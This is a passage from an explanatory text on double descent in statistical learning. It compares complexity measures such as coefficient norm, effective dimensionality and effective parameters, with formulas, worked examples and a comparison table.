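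Feature-similarity complexity also has limitations. For models with fixed features, it does not depend on n, so it cannot locate the interpolation threshold, even though the peak moves whenever n changes. It also does not depend on λ, even though a well-chosen λ removes the peak. For boosting and networks, Allerbo and Schön had to extend the definition because the features change during training. They used the gradient of the prediction with respect to the parameters as the feature vector and averaged the complexity over training steps, weighting each step by the drop in loss. Steps near convergence therefore count for little, but the model may memorise wrong labels during those steps. A different weighting could give a different curve.

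### The norm as an axis

Belkin and colleagues attributed the second descent to the falling norm of the coefficients. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, put that norm on the horizontal axis. They derived formulas for its expected square, N, in linear and random-feature regression. With independent features, signal strength r² and no penalty, the limiting excess risk is

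N − r² if p < n,

√((N − r² + σ²)² + 4r²σ²) − σ² if p > n.

For random features with p > n, the risk increases linearly with the norm N. As p grows past n, the norm and the risk both fall, so the risk has no second descent as the norm increases.

Two fits with the same norm can still have different risks. In Wang and colleagues' random-feature experiment, with n = 100 and a noise variance of 0.01, the fit with p > n always had the lower risk. Their formula for independent features gives the opposite order. With σ² = 1, r² = 5 and N = 6, the excess risk is 1.0 for p < n and 3.9 for p > n. Which fit has the lower risk therefore depends on the features and the signal. Wang and colleagues say that they do not claim the norm is the best measure of capacity.

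### Effective dimensionality

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a quantity from Bayesian statistics accounts for the curve in linear models and deep networks alike. The effective dimensionality of a matrix with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … is

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α),

where α is a positive constant. With α = 1 and eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01, it is 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.01 = 1.5. Applied to the second derivatives of the training loss, it counts the directions in parameter space in which the loss is sharply curved, and so roughly the number of parameters that the data determine.

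In this account, the data determine more parameters as the model grows towards an exact fit. Past that point, all the candidate solutions have the same loss. Flat solutions, whose parameters can change a lot without harming the fit, take up a growing share of the parameter space, and training becomes more likely to find one. Effective dimensionality then falls and prediction improves. Wilson plots this pattern for a deep image classifier of increasing width on CIFAR-100 and for a linear model whose features are noisy copies of the response.

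The explanation is less secure for linear regression than the plot suggests. Curth and colleagues point out that without a penalty α goes to zero, and the effective dimensionality of XᵀX, the matrix of second derivatives, becomes the rank of X, which stays at n for every p > n. If α is instead fixed at a positive value, effective dimensionality still cannot fall as features are added. The non-zero eigenvalues of XᵀX are those of XXᵀ, and each extra feature adds a non-negative term to XXᵀ, so no eigenvalue can fall. In the example with one data point, adding a feature equal to 1 to one equal to 0.1 raises the eigenvalue from 0.01 to 1.01 and, with α = 1, the effective dimensionality from 0.01 to 0.50, while the prediction error from noise falls. Any decline in effective dimensionality past the threshold in a linear model must therefore come from a further choice, such as rescaling the features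 or the loss as p grows. Wilson acknowledges that flatness depends on how one parametrises the model, and that one can easily construct flatter solutions that predict worse.

For deep networks the evidence is a correlation across widths. Wilson adds a formal argument from generalisation bounds. For errors between 0 and 1, a bound of this kind has the form

test error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P) + log(1/δ))/(2n)),

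with probability at least 1 − δ, where P is a weight that the analyst gave the fitted model before seeing the data. Models with short descriptions can receive large weights, so the relevant complexity is compressed size. This fits the second descent, since larger networks with similar training error can compress to smaller files.

The bound is much less informative about interpolating noisy data. If 10% of 10,000 binary labels are flipped at random, a classifier that reproduces every label has to encode the flips, which takes about 4,700 bits on average. The square-root term is then at least 0.40, whereas a consistent interpolating classifier has an error of about 0.10 on noisy test labels. Wilson uses "benign overfitting" in a looser sense, for a model that can fit pure noise and yet predicts well on structured data, and the bounds suit that sense better.

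### Choosing the axis

The measures can be compared by what they need and how they behave along the paths of the 2019 experiments.

| Horizontal axis | What one needs to compute it | Features added past n | Trees added to a forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | the model alone | rises | rises |
| Effective number, training inputs | the weights | stays at n | depends on the forest |
| Effective number, new inputs | the weights and new inputs | falls | falls |
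| Intrinsic count of Patil and colleagues | fits to pure noise | falls | rose in a small simulation |
| Feature similarity | features or kernel at the inputs | rises | rises |
| Norm of the coefficients | the fitted coefficients | falls | not defined |
| Effective dimensionality | second derivatives and α | does not fall at fixed α | not defined |

The simulation in the fourth row comes from Allerbo and Schön, who used 20 points and one input. It shows that two complexity counts, both meant for new inputs, can move in opposite directions on the same forest.

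With so many ways to measure complexity, anyone who wants to remove or keep a second descent can probably find an axis that does so. In the extreme case, plotting test error against itself gives a straight line for every method. An axis chosen after seeing the curve is therefore weak evidence about why the curve has its shape. Changing the axis also doesn't change the errors. In the regression with 100 observations and 50 relevant features, the error is still 2.75 with 90 features and 1.00 with 200.

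*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity for nonlinear models, and that regularisation such as early stopping should prevent the peak anyway. This may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find a peak. The paper also credits double descent with prompting useful methods, including new complexity measures.

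A fairer test is to fix the measure first and then check whether it predicts which of several models will do best. Curth and colleagues tried this with gradient boosting. They combined six limits on tree size with seven learning rates and kept the models whose squared training error fell below 0.0001 within 500 rounds. Training error could not rank these models, but those with fewer effective parameters at the test inputs tended to have lower test error. Calculating the effective parameters required no test labels. Curth and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal, and it concerns a single method. Still, unlike replotting a curve, this test could have counted against the measure.
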